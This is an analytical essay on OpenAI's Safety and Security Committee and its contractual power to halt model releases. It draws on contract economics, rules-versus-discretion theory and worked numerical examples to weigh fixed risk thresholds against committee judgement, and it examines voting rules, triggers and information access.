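Still, the agreements did more than confirm an existing power. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit's board governed the whole enterprise, so one of its committees could stop a launch much as any board can instruct its own company. Afterwards the company had its own board, and the nonprofit needed a contract to preserve the committee's approval right. The memorandum requires one, whereas OpenAI's first plan would have left the committee without that right. The agreements may therefore have added little to the committee's power in September 2025, but without them it might have had much less power a year later.

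### Someone must decide the cases nobody foresaw

OpenAI signed because of the legal bargain. Four general reasons explain why anyone thought this particular power was worth asking for, and why a developer under no pressure from an attorney general might also want it. The first comes from the economics of contracts.

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), asked why one firm would buy another instead of just signing a contract with it. They divided the rights over an asset into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights of control, which cover everything that the contract leaves out. Listing everything is too expensive, so it matters who holds the residual rights. Applied to model releases, the argument goes like this:

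1. A developer can't list in advance every way in which a model could be dangerous.
2. Some release decisions will therefore turn on dangers that the framework omits or measures badly.
3. Somebody will make those decisions, whether or not the framework names a person to do it.
4. So the developer can't avoid discretion, and can only choose who has it.

OpenAI granted the first premise in 2023, when it called its list of tracked risks "almost certainly not exhaustive" and its estimates of the thresholds "speculative". The sycophantic GPT-4o update is an example of the second. As for the third, the CEO decides by default under OpenAI's framework.

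This argument supports giving the decision to somebody, but not specifically to a committee. In Grossman and Hart's model, giving control to one side strengthens its incentive to invest in the relationship and weakens the other side's, so the right allocation depends on whose effort matters more. Managers might put less into an ambitious product if a committee could stop it at the end, though they might also put more into showing that it is safe. They also know the AI model better than a few outside directors do, which favours leaving the decision with them. The case for a committee therefore depends on the managers' interests as well as on the gaps in the framework.

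One could also question whether the power to halt is a residual right. If a framework permits a developer to release a model below a threshold, it already covers the case, so a committee that stops the release is overriding a term rather than filling a gap. Whether this objection holds depends on what the thresholds were for. OpenAI called its 2023 framework "just one piece" of its approach to safety, so the company presumably never meant a result below the thresholds to prove that a model was safe in every respect.

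This argument may fit the attorneys general even better than it fits OpenAI. State lawyers in 2025 could hardly have written a good test for models that OpenAI had not yet trained, but they could specify who would decide on their release.

### Those who gain from a launch should not be its only judges

Biased and unbiased judges will mostly agree when the evidence about a model is clear. But evidence about new models is often ambiguous, and people tend to resolve ambiguity in favour of what they want. Even honest managers will want a launch to happen if their pay, shares and reputations depend on it. A launch should therefore also require someone who gains less from it to agree, or at least not to object.

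Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs a research centre at Georgetown University, argued in an interview carried in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) that the leading developers are in a race and are improvising because there is no settled science of how to build advanced AI safely. That leaves room for judgement about what is safe, and the race pushes that judgement towards release. Toner doubted that any of these companies, not just OpenAI, would think about the risk as the public would want while a competitor was close behind.

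Someone who accepts all of this may still doubt that OpenAI's committee is the right judge. In 2025, Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board. The safety researcher Paul Christiano became the second in September 2026, making two out of eleven, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year. The nonprofit also stands to gain a lot of money from faster releases. Its 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and it will receive more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A tenfold rise would make the original stake alone worth about $1.3 trillion. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the additional shares could bias the committee's decisions on releases.

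That money would go to charity and not to the directors, so the temptation is presumably weaker than a founder's. But it could be harder to recognise, because a director could sincerely believe that another trillion dollars for medical research would benefit humanity, and that this is part of the mission. Under the memorandum, the company's directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests on safety questions. The OpenAI Foundation is a stockholder, so a strict reading would rule out this reasoning, but nobody can check what a director is thinking.

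A different worry is that a disinterested judge would be too cautious. People would blame the committee for a disaster after a release it allowed, while few would notice the benefits lost to a halt. The more independent the committee is, the less it shares in those benefits. OpenAI's leaders also think holding models back can make the world less safe. The Los Angeles Times quotes Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, arguing that wide access lets more people help society adapt. This is a good reason to want a committee that weighs public benefits as well as harms, which it could do under OpenAI's mission, but a weaker reason to leave the decision with people who also consider revenue.

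### A promise that somebody else can enforce

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that being able to bind oneself can be an advantage. One of his examples is a corporation's "right" to be sued. A company that no one could sue would struggle to borrow money, because lenders couldn't enforce its promises.

A developer that promises to hold back dangerous models has this problem. Suppose that, once a model is ready, releasing it would bring the developer a gain of $b$. Let $c$ be the expected cost of harm that the developer itself would bear, and $h$ the expected harm to everyone else. Leaving aside benefits to users, the release does more harm than good when $b < c + h$. But the developer profits from it whenever $b > c$. So in the range

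$$c < b < c + h$$

the developer ought to hold the model back and will want to release it. Everyone can see this beforehand, so they have reason to doubt the promise even if the developer is sincere when it makes it. If breaking the promise costs the developer a further $k$, through lawsuits or a damaged reputation, it will hold back only when $b - c < k$. For a very lucrative model, $k$ may be too small. A body that can actually stop the release takes the choice away.

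The memorandum helps make OpenAI's commitment binding. Neither side can terminate it alone, and OpenAI agreed that San Francisco's Superior Court would resolve disputes, which is close to Schelling's right to be sued.

The main weakness is that OpenAI promised to keep a committee with the power to halt releases, but nobody required the committee to use that power. If four directors approve a dangerous model, OpenAI has still complied with paragraph 11. Not For Private Gain points out that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, because the nonprofit's directors owe duties to the mission. But the memorandum does not require OpenAI to report individual release decisions to Bonta. He would have to find out about the decision and then show why the committee made it, probably after the release.

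OpenAI's history gives another reason for doubt. The profit caps of 2019 were also a structural promise, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, wrote then that if OpenAI succeeded, all but a fraction of the value would go back to the world. Obsolete observed that the caps would matter only if OpenAI did extraordinarily well, and inferred that investors wanted them removed because that had started to look possible. If so, the promise disappeared at about the time it might have begun to limit investors' returns. The attorneys general who now protect the committee's power could have contested that change but allowed it.

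### Consent, staff and public trust

Even a developer that cared only about profit could accept a strict committee. It needs things that other people can refuse, such as a regulator's consent or a skilled researcher's labour, and they may be more willing to provide them if someone is able to stop the developer. Let $B$ be the value of what it gets, $n$ the number of halts against management's wishes that it expects, and $L$ the average loss from each. Accepting the committee pays when

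$$B > nL.$$

There is strong evidence that accepting a stricter body helps a developer win regulatory consent, since OpenAI got it on exactly these terms. The evidence that it reassures staff is thin, because the employees who told Obsolete they were happy the nonprofit would stay in control were talking about the nonprofit in general and may not have thought about the committee. Public trust was conditional from the start. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode and a prominent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic, but that the commitments could also "just be the words on paper".

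Accepting such a body could put off investors, who may prefer a company that nobody can stop. OpenAI wrote to Bonta in May 2025 that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds because of its nonprofit governance, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. SoftBank, however, approved the remaining billions of its investment when the October terms, including the power to halt releases, were settled. This suggests that it could accept the power, perhaps because it thought the investment was worthwhile despite the power, or because it expected the committee to use it rarely, if ever.

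This last argument also supports the committee less than its advocates would like, because a developer that accepts oversight to obtain consent needs the oversight to look convincing only until it has that consent. After that, it benefits from keeping $n$ small, which it can do by building safer models or by having a more agreeable committee.

### A costly commitment or a cheap signal?

Sceptics can therefore accept the whole history and draw the opposite conclusion. OpenAI gave a committee made up mostly of its own company's directors a power that it said already existed, and received something extremely valuable in return. On this view, conceding the power makes a developer look careful, but a careless developer could do the same just as easily.

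The inequality above shows when they would be right. Suppose a careful developer expects $n_1$ halts that its managers oppose and a reckless one expects $n_2$, with $n_2 > n_1$. Accepting the committee tells outsiders which kind of developer they are dealing with only if

$$n_1 L < B < n_2 L,$$

so that the careful developer accepts and the reckless one refuses. If consent were worth $20 billion and each halt cost $1 billion, to pick round numbers, even a developer that expected 15 contested halts would sign. A compliant committee makes matters worse by pushing $n_2$ towards zero. Given how much OpenAI stood to gain in October 2025, its signature alone is weak evidence of anything about its intentions.

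Some critics see the same pattern in politics. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported that Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to a group opposing restrictive AI rules while OpenAI's executives called for federal rules. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, which formed to counter that group, accused industry leaders of paying "lip service" to regulation. The donation is only loosely relevant, because OpenAI says the couple gave the money in a personal capacity, and someone could coherently oppose many government rules while supporting a strict committee inside the company.

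The committee's rare use of its power doesn't show whether that power is effective. Not For Private Gain recounts Kolter's May 2026 testimony that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no pushback. A compliant committee will seldom act, but so will an effective one, because staff will anticipate its objections and fix problems before it sees the model.

The strongest evidence of OpenAI's commitment would be the committee halting a model that met the thresholds, despite management's open opposition, while a rival was already selling something similar. That would show that the committee was willing to impose a large cost and that OpenAI was willing to bear it. The two delays that met no pushback are much weaker evidence. The commitment would also look more solid if the committee's members then kept their seats and got the information they asked for at the next launch than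 if the board quietly replaced them.

Internal records could show whether the committee's power affects releases even when the committee doesn't use it. If teams added safeguards or moved a launch date because they expected the committee to object, messages and drafts from before its review should show this. Outsiders rarely see such records. Kolter's testimony became public only because Musk sued, and California's lawsuit might make more public.

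A stock market listing would be another test, because OpenAI would have new shareholders to please and a reason to weaken the committee's power. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. If OpenAI kept those rights and told buyers plainly that four people can stop a flagship product that has passed every test, its shares might sell for less. A developer that kept the power only for show would have little reason to accept a lower price.

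OpenAI could also publish the 2024 resolution and the contract that gives the committee its approval right. Doing so would be embarrassing if the documents contain exceptions that Kolter and the company haven't mentioned, but would otherwise have little downside. Companies can have ordinary legal reasons for keeping contracts private, so not publishing them is only mild evidence of such exceptions.

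## When is case-by-case judgement better than a fixed threshold?

OpenAI's four-person committee can make releases safer only if it sometimes spots a danger that the published thresholds miss, without stopping too many harmless models. That is difficult, and economists and psychologists have good reasons to think that people who follow a rule often do better than people who judge each case individually. For model releases, judgement seems to work better than a rule when the people deciding know something that the tests don't measure, and when a wrongful release does much more harm than a needless delay.

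### Sensible decisions that add up to a bad policy

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) makes a well-known argument for rules. It shows that even a government that wants only what is best for society and knows exactly what its policies will do can do worse by picking the best policy at each moment than by committing to a rule.

"Rules Rather than Discretion" gives the example of a flood plain where it would be better if nobody built houses. If people do build there, the best response is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. A government that always does what is best in the circumstances will therefore build the dams, and people who foresee this will build the houses. They would stay away if they knew no dams were coming.

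The mathematics is short. Let $S$ measure how well society does, let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the government's policies in two periods, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be people's choices. People look ahead, so their early choice depends on the policy they expect later: $x_1 = X_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ and $x_2 = X_2(x_1, \pi_1, \pi_2)$. A government that waits until period two and then does its best will choose $\pi_2$ so that

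$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} = 0.$$

The best overall plan has to satisfy a longer condition:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2} + \frac{\partial X_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} + \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial X_2}{\partial x_1}\right] = 0.$$

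The added term is the effect of the policy people expect in period two on what they do in period one. In the flood plain example, it is the effect of expected dams on house-building. By period two the houses are already built, so the government leaves the term out. The background paper for the two economists' 2004 Nobel Prize describes this time consistency problem as the key insight of their article.

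The same thing can happen with a model launch. Suppose the people who approve releases see that customers are waiting for a finished model and that the remaining risk is modest, so they release it with some extra monitoring. That may be the best decision at that stage. But a team that expects it has less reason to build in safeguards earlier, when they would have been easier to add. A threshold that everybody knows will stop the launch gives the team that reason. This problem would remain even if the developer cared about the public as much as about itself, so it is separate from the conflict of interest that makes a developer's promises hard to believe.

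Kydland and Prescott also wanted rules to be simple, so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks them, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that new monetary and fiscal rules might take effect only after a two-year delay. OpenAI's framework falls well short of both standards, because it doesn't define "sufficiently minimize" and the company's leadership can easily revise it.

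The argument for fixed rules works only where people adjust to the decision they expect. Kydland and Prescott describe economic planning as a game against rational agents, not against nature. A committee's future decision doesn't affect whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, but what a team expects the committee to decide does affect how much effort it puts into safeguards. The argument is therefore a good reason for firm rules about what a team must do before launch, and a weaker one for a fixed formula that estimates how dangerous the model is.

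It also creates a difficulty for the committee's power to demand more than the thresholds require. The article also uses the example of patents. Once somebody has made an invention, society does best by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expect this will invent less. Similarly, once a team has spent a year building safeguards to meet a published threshold, the committee can demand more and get it, because the work is already done. If teams come to expect this, they have less reason to aim at the published threshold. A committee that wants teams to take the threshold seriously should therefore need a good reason to ask for more.

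### Formulas and experts

Psychologists have compared rules with judgement directly. In a typical study, a person and a formula are each used to predict something about somebody, such as a diagnosis, from the same information, such as test results and life history. Researchers call it the clinical method when a person thinks the case over and perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and the mechanical method when an equation or some other fixed procedure produces the prediction.

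*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed 136 studies comparing informal judgement with mechanical prediction, and concluded that the mechanical method was almost always at least as accurate. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a later meta-analysis of studies of human health and behaviour, found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

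These numbers count against expert judgement, though less than people sometimes claim, because the formula had no substantial advantage in more than half of the studies. But an expert committee is slower and more expensive than an equation, which is a reason to prefer the equation when the two perform about equally well.

If the results carry over to AI, they count against the judgement of OpenAI's staff as much as the committee's. The Safety Advisory Group's "holistic judgment" is the clinical method, and the committee then adds a second clinical judgement.

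It is less clear how far these results apply to AI releases. A formula is usually accurate because it was fitted to past cases with known outcomes, and nobody has a record of a few hundred frontier models showing which ones caused a catastrophe. OpenAI's staff set the threshold for High by judgement. Somebody who follows it is therefore relying on that earlier judgement and not on a fitted equation, though OpenAI made the judgement before it had a particular model to sell.

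The studies are also about how to combine information and don't settle who should collect it. Grove and Meehl list interviewers' ratings among the facts that a formula can use. OpenAI could similarly have applied a rule to its testers' unease about the sycophantic GPT-4o update, such as delaying a launch by a week if two out of ten experienced testers object. That would have used the testers' judgement without giving anyone discretion over the launch.

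A formula cannot use a fact that nobody thought to include in it. Suppose a model has passed every test, and on the evening before launch an engineer discovers that somebody has stolen the software that filters dangerous requests and is studying it for weaknesses. This has probably never happened to the developer before, so no formula has a weight for it, but any sensible person would wait. I think the psychological evidence counts strongly against a committee that only reweighs scores staff have already weighed, but much less against one that acts on facts the scores leave out.

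### Why every rule gets some cases wrong

The case for judgement is that a rule can fit some cases badly. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Schauer (1991) describes a rule as a generalisation that people follow even in those cases. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, but it also excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds (in Schauer's terms, it is over-inclusive) and allows some reckless adults to drive (it is under-inclusive). Even a rule that seems to fit perfectly may fail in a situation that nobody imagined when writing it.

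A risk threshold is over-inclusive when it holds back a model that would have done no harm, and under-inclusive when it lets through a dangerous one, for instance because the danger lies outside the tracked categories.

Schauer compares the mistakes people make by faithfully following a rule, even when it fits badly, with those they would make if they could depart from it. He weighs each set by multiplying how often the mistakes happen by how much harm they do. In his example, a police officer wants to bug a suspect without the court order that the law demands. She may be right that this would do more good than harm, but many people, Schauer included, would still hesitate to let her decide, because officers with that power would sometimes be wrong about when to use it. The result can differ between groups of decision-makers, so neither following the rule nor allowing departures is always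 better.

Rules also determine who decides. In *Playing by the Rules*, Schauer (1991) defends them as a way to divide power among decision-makers. On this view, even an executive with excellent judgement shouldn't waive a threshold if doing so is not their job.

### Few launches, and no two alike

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, turns the choice into a question of when to do the work. With a rule, lawmakers settle what it requires before people act. With a standard, such as "drive safely", a court settles this afterwards. Rules cost more to write, and standards cost more to apply. Let $F$ be the extra cost of writing the rule, $r$ the cost of applying it to one case, and $s$ the cost of deciding one case under the standard. For $n$ cases, the rule is cheaper when

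$$F + nr < ns, \quad \text{or} \quad n > \frac{F}{s - r}.$$

Suppose a good threshold takes experts 60 weeks of work to write and one week to apply, while judging a launch from scratch takes six. The threshold saves five weeks per launch, so recovering the time spent writing it takes twelve launches. A developer with four major launches a year would need three years, by which time the threshold may be out of date. This favours judgement for new kinds of danger and rules for problems that recur with every model, such as users trying to trick it into giving forbidden help.

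Engineers also make many decisions during training that depend on what the developer will later require, and a published threshold lets them look up those requirements without asking a committee. If $n$ includes those decisions as well as launches, a rule may be worth the effort of writing it long before the twelfth launch.

Kaplow treats when a decision is made as separate from how complex it is, so a rule set in advance can be more detailed than a standard applied case by case. The complaint that OpenAI's thresholds are too simple is therefore, by itself, an argument for more detailed thresholds. Discretion is worth having only for dangers that nobody could have specified in advance with reasonable effort.

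### Should a threshold decide or inform?

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) ask how much weight a threshold should carry. They distinguish risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, from capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's High and Critical levels. American aviation, for example, uses a risk threshold under which the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

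The case for setting limits in advance is mostly about motivated reasoning. A company that has already built a model has a strong incentive to argue that its risk is acceptable, and a limit chosen beforehand makes this harder. But somebody who can't change the limit can still produce a low risk estimate, and the uncertainty about AI risks leaves plenty of room to do so. There is little data from past incidents, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know about their models, and governments, which know more about potential attackers.

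They conclude that, as long as the estimates are unreliable, risk thresholds should inform decisions about development and release but not determine them. For example, crossing a threshold could require the company to notify its board or a regulator, which might have a veto. It could also trigger deeper testing.

This argument supports OpenAI's arrangement only in part. The veto in the paper's example applies when a model crosses a threshold, whereas the SSC may act when a model has crossed none. The paper's use of "inform" also allows judgement to lead to either more or less caution. For example, a company might consider a rival's plans, or keep a capability threshold that looks too lax because the capability brings large benefits. Under paragraph 11, the argument against mechanical thresholds applies only where it leads to more caution.

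More recent work suggests that developers rarely apply thresholds mechanically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a threshold paired with a required response an if-then commitment. In 2025, however, several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they couldn't rule out a crossing. When developers can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, someone has to decide whether to respond as if it had.

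*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an example from Anthropic, which develops Claude. Under a policy that Anthropic has since replaced, a model could keep its existing protections while it was "sufficiently below" the thresholds. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made the final decision on whether it was. A committee that halted a release under such a policy would overrule two executives' judgement of the evidence, which departs less from the rules than overruling a measurement would.

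### A rule in one direction and judgement in the other

One-way discretion combines a fixed threshold with case-by-case judgement. A release that the threshold forbids cannot go ahead, even if the threshold fits the case badly. But the committee may judge a release that the threshold permits against the threshold's purpose, and stop it on those grounds.

Schauer thinks that American judges often treat legal rules as presumptions, which they follow unless they have a very strong reason not to. A committee could treat a passed threshold the same way and halt a release only on strong evidence. Paragraph 11 doesn't require this, but it would partly protect teams that have worked hard to meet the published standard.

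Schauer acknowledges that it is hard to see how anyone could know there is no strong reason against a release without examining everything. He tentatively suggests that a decision-maker can take a quick look and follow the rule unless something stands out. That is practical for a small committee, but a quick look will tend to miss subtle problems, such as a few testers' sense that a model is slightly off.

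Lawyers may also find it odd that the SSC can use its discretion to be stricter than the published thresholds. Schauer imagines a restaurant with a "no dogs" rule. Someone who admits a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule, and someone who also turns away bears and pigs widens it. Widening seems to assert more authority, because it forbids something that the rule allows. The SSC widens the rule in this way when it stops a release that the thresholds would allow. But Schauer adds that this intuition depends on whether one thinks it is worse to use power wrongly or to wrongly fail to use it, and by how much. Wrongful uses are a serious worry for a citizen facing the police, but they matter less when a company has agreed to the restriction and the people at risk are mostly outsiders.

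Allowing the committee to be stricter than the thresholds, but not more lenient, also removes discretion where it is most dangerous, because pressure to launch pushes towards leniency. Outsiders can still easily check for violations, since any release that the thresholds clearly forbid is one, whatever the committee thought of it.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how good the committee has to be. Suppose developers bring 1,000 candidate models to the point of release, and 50 of them are dangerous. Tests flag 80% of the dangerous models (40) and 10% of the 950 safe ones (95). That leaves 865 models that pass, 10 of them dangerous.

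A committee now reviews those 865 models. It stops half of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, 10% of the safe ones. Assume that each halt lasts until the developer has fixed the danger or shown that there isn't one. The committee then prevents 5 dangerous releases and delays about 86 safe ones. Let $D$ be the harm from a dangerous release and $d$ the harm from a needless delay. The committee does more good than harm when $5D > 85.5d$, which means when a dangerous release is more than about 17 times as harmful as a needless delay.

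More generally, let $p$ be the share of dangerous models among those that pass the tests, $h$ the share of dangerous models that the committee halts, and $f$ the share of safe models that it halts. The committee pays when

$$\frac{D}{d} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{f}{h}.$$

The first factor depends on the tests and is 855 to 10 here, while the second depends on the committee's skill. If the committee does no better than chance, $f$ equals $h$, and a dangerous release has to be about 86 times as harmful as a needless delay for the committee's halts to be worthwhile. But if it is that harmful, halting every model that passed would also be worthwhile, so it would make more sense to tighten the thresholds than to set up a committee that guesses.

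| | Dangerous models released | Safe models delayed by the committee | Needless delays that a dangerous release must outweigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| No committee | 10 | 0 | Not applicable |
| Skilled committee | 5 | About 86 | About 17 |
| Committee no better than chance | 9 | About 86 | About 86 |
| Skilled committee, but tests now catch only 60% | 10 | About 86 | No safety gain at any price |

Whether 17 is a high bar depends on which product is delayed and for how long. If each dangerous release had a 5% chance of causing $200 billion in damage, which OpenAI's framework would count as severe, its expected cost would be $10 billion. The skilled committee would then be worth having as long as a needless delay cost less than about a seventeenth of that, or $585 million. A two-week delay to a minor product surely costs less, but a six-month delay to a flagship model might cost more.

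The same numbers show when a committee should have one-way discretion, meaning the power to be stricter than the thresholds but not more lenient. If the committee could also release models that the tests had flagged, and judged them with the same skill, it would recognise half of the 40 dangerous ones and 90% of the 95 safe ones. It would then release about 86 safe models and 20 dangerous ones. This would do more good than harm only if a dangerous release were less than about 4 times as bad as a needless delay. If it is more than 17 times as bad, the committee should have one-way discretion. If it is between 4 and 17 times as bad, the committee should have no discretion in either direction.

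A committee is worth adding only if it also gets better results than a stricter threshold would. Together, the tests and the skilled committee stop 45 of the 50 dangerous models and 19% of the safe ones. If the developer could get the same results by lowering the score at which its tests flag a model, it wouldn't need the committee and could keep a rule that everyone can check. The committee probably can't do better than that unless it has information that the tests don't provide.

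None of these rates comes from real launches, and too few launches happen each year for anyone to estimate them well. The example mainly shows that how often the committee acts matters less than how well it tells dangerous models from safe ones. A committee that halted 10% of the dangerous models and only 1% of the safe ones would prevent one dangerous release and delay about 9 safe models. It would break even if preventing one dangerous release were worth about 9 needless delays, half as many as the busier committee would need.

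### Arbitrary or overcautious halts

Without a written standard, the committee might stop one model and pass a similar one a month later. Managers couldn't predict its decisions, and outsiders couldn't tell which of the two was wrong. The committee can reduce this problem by giving reasons and by strongly presuming that a model within the published thresholds should be released. Some unpredictability would remain, because if the committee's reasons were fully predictable, it could have written them down as a rule.

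An arbitrary decision to stop a release does less damage than an arbitrary ruling in a criminal court, because it loses the company money and makes its users wait but doesn't put anybody in prison. Staff also use unwritten judgement before the committee sees the model, when they decide whether the safeguards are sufficient, so it would be strange to object to discretion only at the stage where it can stop a launch.

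The risk of excessive caution is harder to dismiss. British safety law has a principle that a company must reduce a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Koessler and colleagues note that critics have called this principle vague and blamed it for harmful risk aversion and for stifling innovation. The SSC's power is vaguer still, since the committee isn't required to compare costs with benefits.

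One-way discretion makes the bias worse in one respect, because the committee can add false alarms to those from the tests but can't correct any. In the worked example, the 95 safe models the tests wrongly flagged stay blocked, however obvious the mistake, unless the developer rewrites the threshold. Schauer has some sympathy with the view that people worry too much about officials who act wrongly and too little about officials who wrongly fail to act. How much that view supports the committee's power depends on the ratio of $D$ to $d$, and people who disagree about AI risk will disagree about that ratio by a factor of hundreds.

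### What a needless delay costs

The developer's lost revenue is only part of $d$. Users also lose whatever they would have done with the model in the meantime. A model that finds software flaws could have helped defenders fix them, and a model that is good at biology could have sped up medical research. The people who would have benefited don't know that they would have, so they are unlikely to complain to the committee.

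There seems to be no published estimate of these losses for any AI release, so each side can easily assume a number that suits its argument. The losses are limited because a halt only delays most benefits, and users still have the previous model in the meantime, so they lose only the improvement. The committee can also limit the losses by asking for narrower measures, such as letting vetted defenders have the model first.

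If a rival already sells a similar model, users lose little from a halt because they can switch, but the halt also prevents little harm for the same reason. The developer's own losses are largest when competition is this close, so a halt may cost it a great deal and change fairly little for anyone else, unless the model is more dangerous than the rival's in some way that the committee can identify.

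### When a backstop weakens the tests

The last row of the table is the most worrying. Staff who know that a committee will review every model after them may test less thoroughly or pass borderline models. If the tests then catch only 60% of the dangerous models, 20 get through, the committee stops half of them, and 10 reach the public. The same number would reach the public with good tests and no committee, so the developer has delayed about 86 safe models without any safety benefit.

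The committee would look more successful in this situation because it would catch 10 dangerous models, up from 5. Anyone who judged it by that number would miss that the tests had deteriorated.

The slip has to be fairly large to wipe out the whole gain. If the tests miss a share $m$ of dangerous models without a committee and $m'$ with one, the committee still reduces dangerous releases as long as

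$$m'(1 - h) < m.$$

When $h$ is one half, the gain disappears once the tests miss twice as many dangerous models. If the share they catch fell from 80% to 70%, that would remove half the gain.

The committee's power could also lead staff to test models more thoroughly. Under a pure threshold, a team needs only a low risk estimate to release a model, which is why Koessler and colleagues worry that thresholds encourage artificially low estimates. If a committee can halt the release anyway, the team has less to gain from a flattering estimate and more from a thorough test that answers the committee's likely questions. Whether testing improves or worsens probably depends on whether the committee examines how staff tested the model or only reads their conclusions. A developer could find out by having outside experts retest a random sample of the models that passed and checking whether the share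 of missed dangers rises after the committee starts work.

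## How is such a power designed, and how do developers differ?

A committee that notices a danger the tests missed can still fail to stop the launch, because it may learn about the model too late or lack the votes. This depends largely on the committee's written rules. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, 2023) divides the design into five questions: what the board is responsible for, what legal form it takes, who sits on it, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and what resources it needs. The paper describes options for each question without recommending a single design, which seems right because the choices affect each other. For example, a board outside the company can be more independent, but it relies on the company for most of its information.

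OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the nonprofit parent and oversees the subsidiary's launches. Most of what outsiders know about its design is in paragraphs 8 to 10 of the October 2025 memorandum.

### Approval or objection

If the committee reaches no decision because its members are divided or out of time, a launch that needs its approval is blocked, but a launch that can proceed unless the committee objects goes ahead. The two rules give the same result when the members agree and have done their reading.

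Suppose four members decide by majority, and each would independently object to a particular model with a probability of 30%. Under an approval rule, the launch needs three votes in favour, so two objections are enough to stop it. The chance of that is

$$1 - 0.7^4 - 4(0.3)(0.7^3) \approx 35\%.$$

Under an objection rule, three members must vote to stop it, and the chance falls to

$$4(0.3^3)(0.7) + 0.3^4 \approx 8\%.$$

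The same people with the same opinions stop the model four times as often under the approval rule. With a fifth member, three votes decide the outcome under either rule, so the chance of stopping the model is about 16% under both. Real members' opinions aren't independent, since they read the same reports, and OpenAI hasn't published how the committee votes. But the SSC had four members until September 2026, and four remain whenever one of the five is away.

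Paragraph 9 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General seems to provide for an approval power. It requires the nonprofit and the company to sign a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. "Effective" could mean that the company must wait for a yes, or that a looser arrangement would work the same way in practice.

The paragraph adds that the right should be consistent with practice before the restructuring, which doesn't help much. In September 2024, Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* described a power to delay releases, which sounds more like a right to object. So the contract may use the word "approval" for a process in which launches go ahead unless someone objects.

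OpenAI hasn't published the contract, but California's attorney general should have a copy, because paragraph 9 requires that he promptly receive it and any material amendment. The board's resolution of 15 September 2024 is also unpublished, but the memorandum calls it a unanimous written consent, a procedure in which a board acts without a meeting and every director must agree. Sam Altman was a director at the time, so he presumably agreed to the committee's powers in writing.

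Requiring the committee to approve each release is safer than only letting it object, but it makes the committee a bottleneck. OpenAI changes its products constantly, and a handful of part-time directors can't vote on every change. A developer could require approval for new flagship models and allow objections to everything else, but someone would then have to decide which launches are important enough to need approval.

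### Triggers and timing

A committee that may be stricter than the published thresholds needs a trigger for its reviews that doesn't depend on those thresholds. If staff sent it only models that had reached OpenAI's High level, it would never see a model that tests had wrongly placed below High.

OpenAI's safety committee has this power over "major" releases. OpenAI does not seem to have publicly defined the word, so the managers who want a launch may also decide whether it is major. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 probably would not have counted, because it changed a model that ChatGPT's users already had. SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices* reported in 2024 that the committee would review models during development and after release, which would give it a chance to catch a mistake like that one late.

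A developer could add triggers for review that management doesn't control. The committee could have the right to review any launch it chooses, or a safety researcher could have the right to refer one to it. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier suggest that an ethics board might serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. If a committee with the power to halt releases did the same, it would hear about cases that managers would rather not discuss.

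When the committee receives the safety report matters almost as much. If staff need ten days to repeat a test, a committee that gets the report three weeks before launch can read for a week and still ask for a retest without moving the date. If it gets the report three days before launch, every serious question causes a delay, and members who don't want a reputation for obstruction will ask fewer questions. OpenAI has not published a minimum notice period for the SSC.

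OpenAI says its Safety and Security Committee oversees the newer safety reviews at each stage of a model's life, which might help. If the committee studied a model when staff began using it, it would know the model fairly well by launch. But its oversight could also consist of reading a quarterly summary of the reviews.

### What the committee gets to see

Under paragraph 10, the SSC's chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He receives everything the company regularly shares with its board, plus any other information the board gets about AI safety and security. Delaware obtained similar terms. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* quotes them as giving him "all director information regarding safety and security".

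Both versions entitle the chair to see only what the directors see. If managers never tell the board about a worrying test, paragraph 10 doesn't entitle the chair to the result. The Preparedness Framework partly closes this gap by letting the committee demand information, but the committee can only demand information it suspects exists. Before the GPT-4o update, a summary for directors would probably have reported the good test scores and left out the testers' unease.

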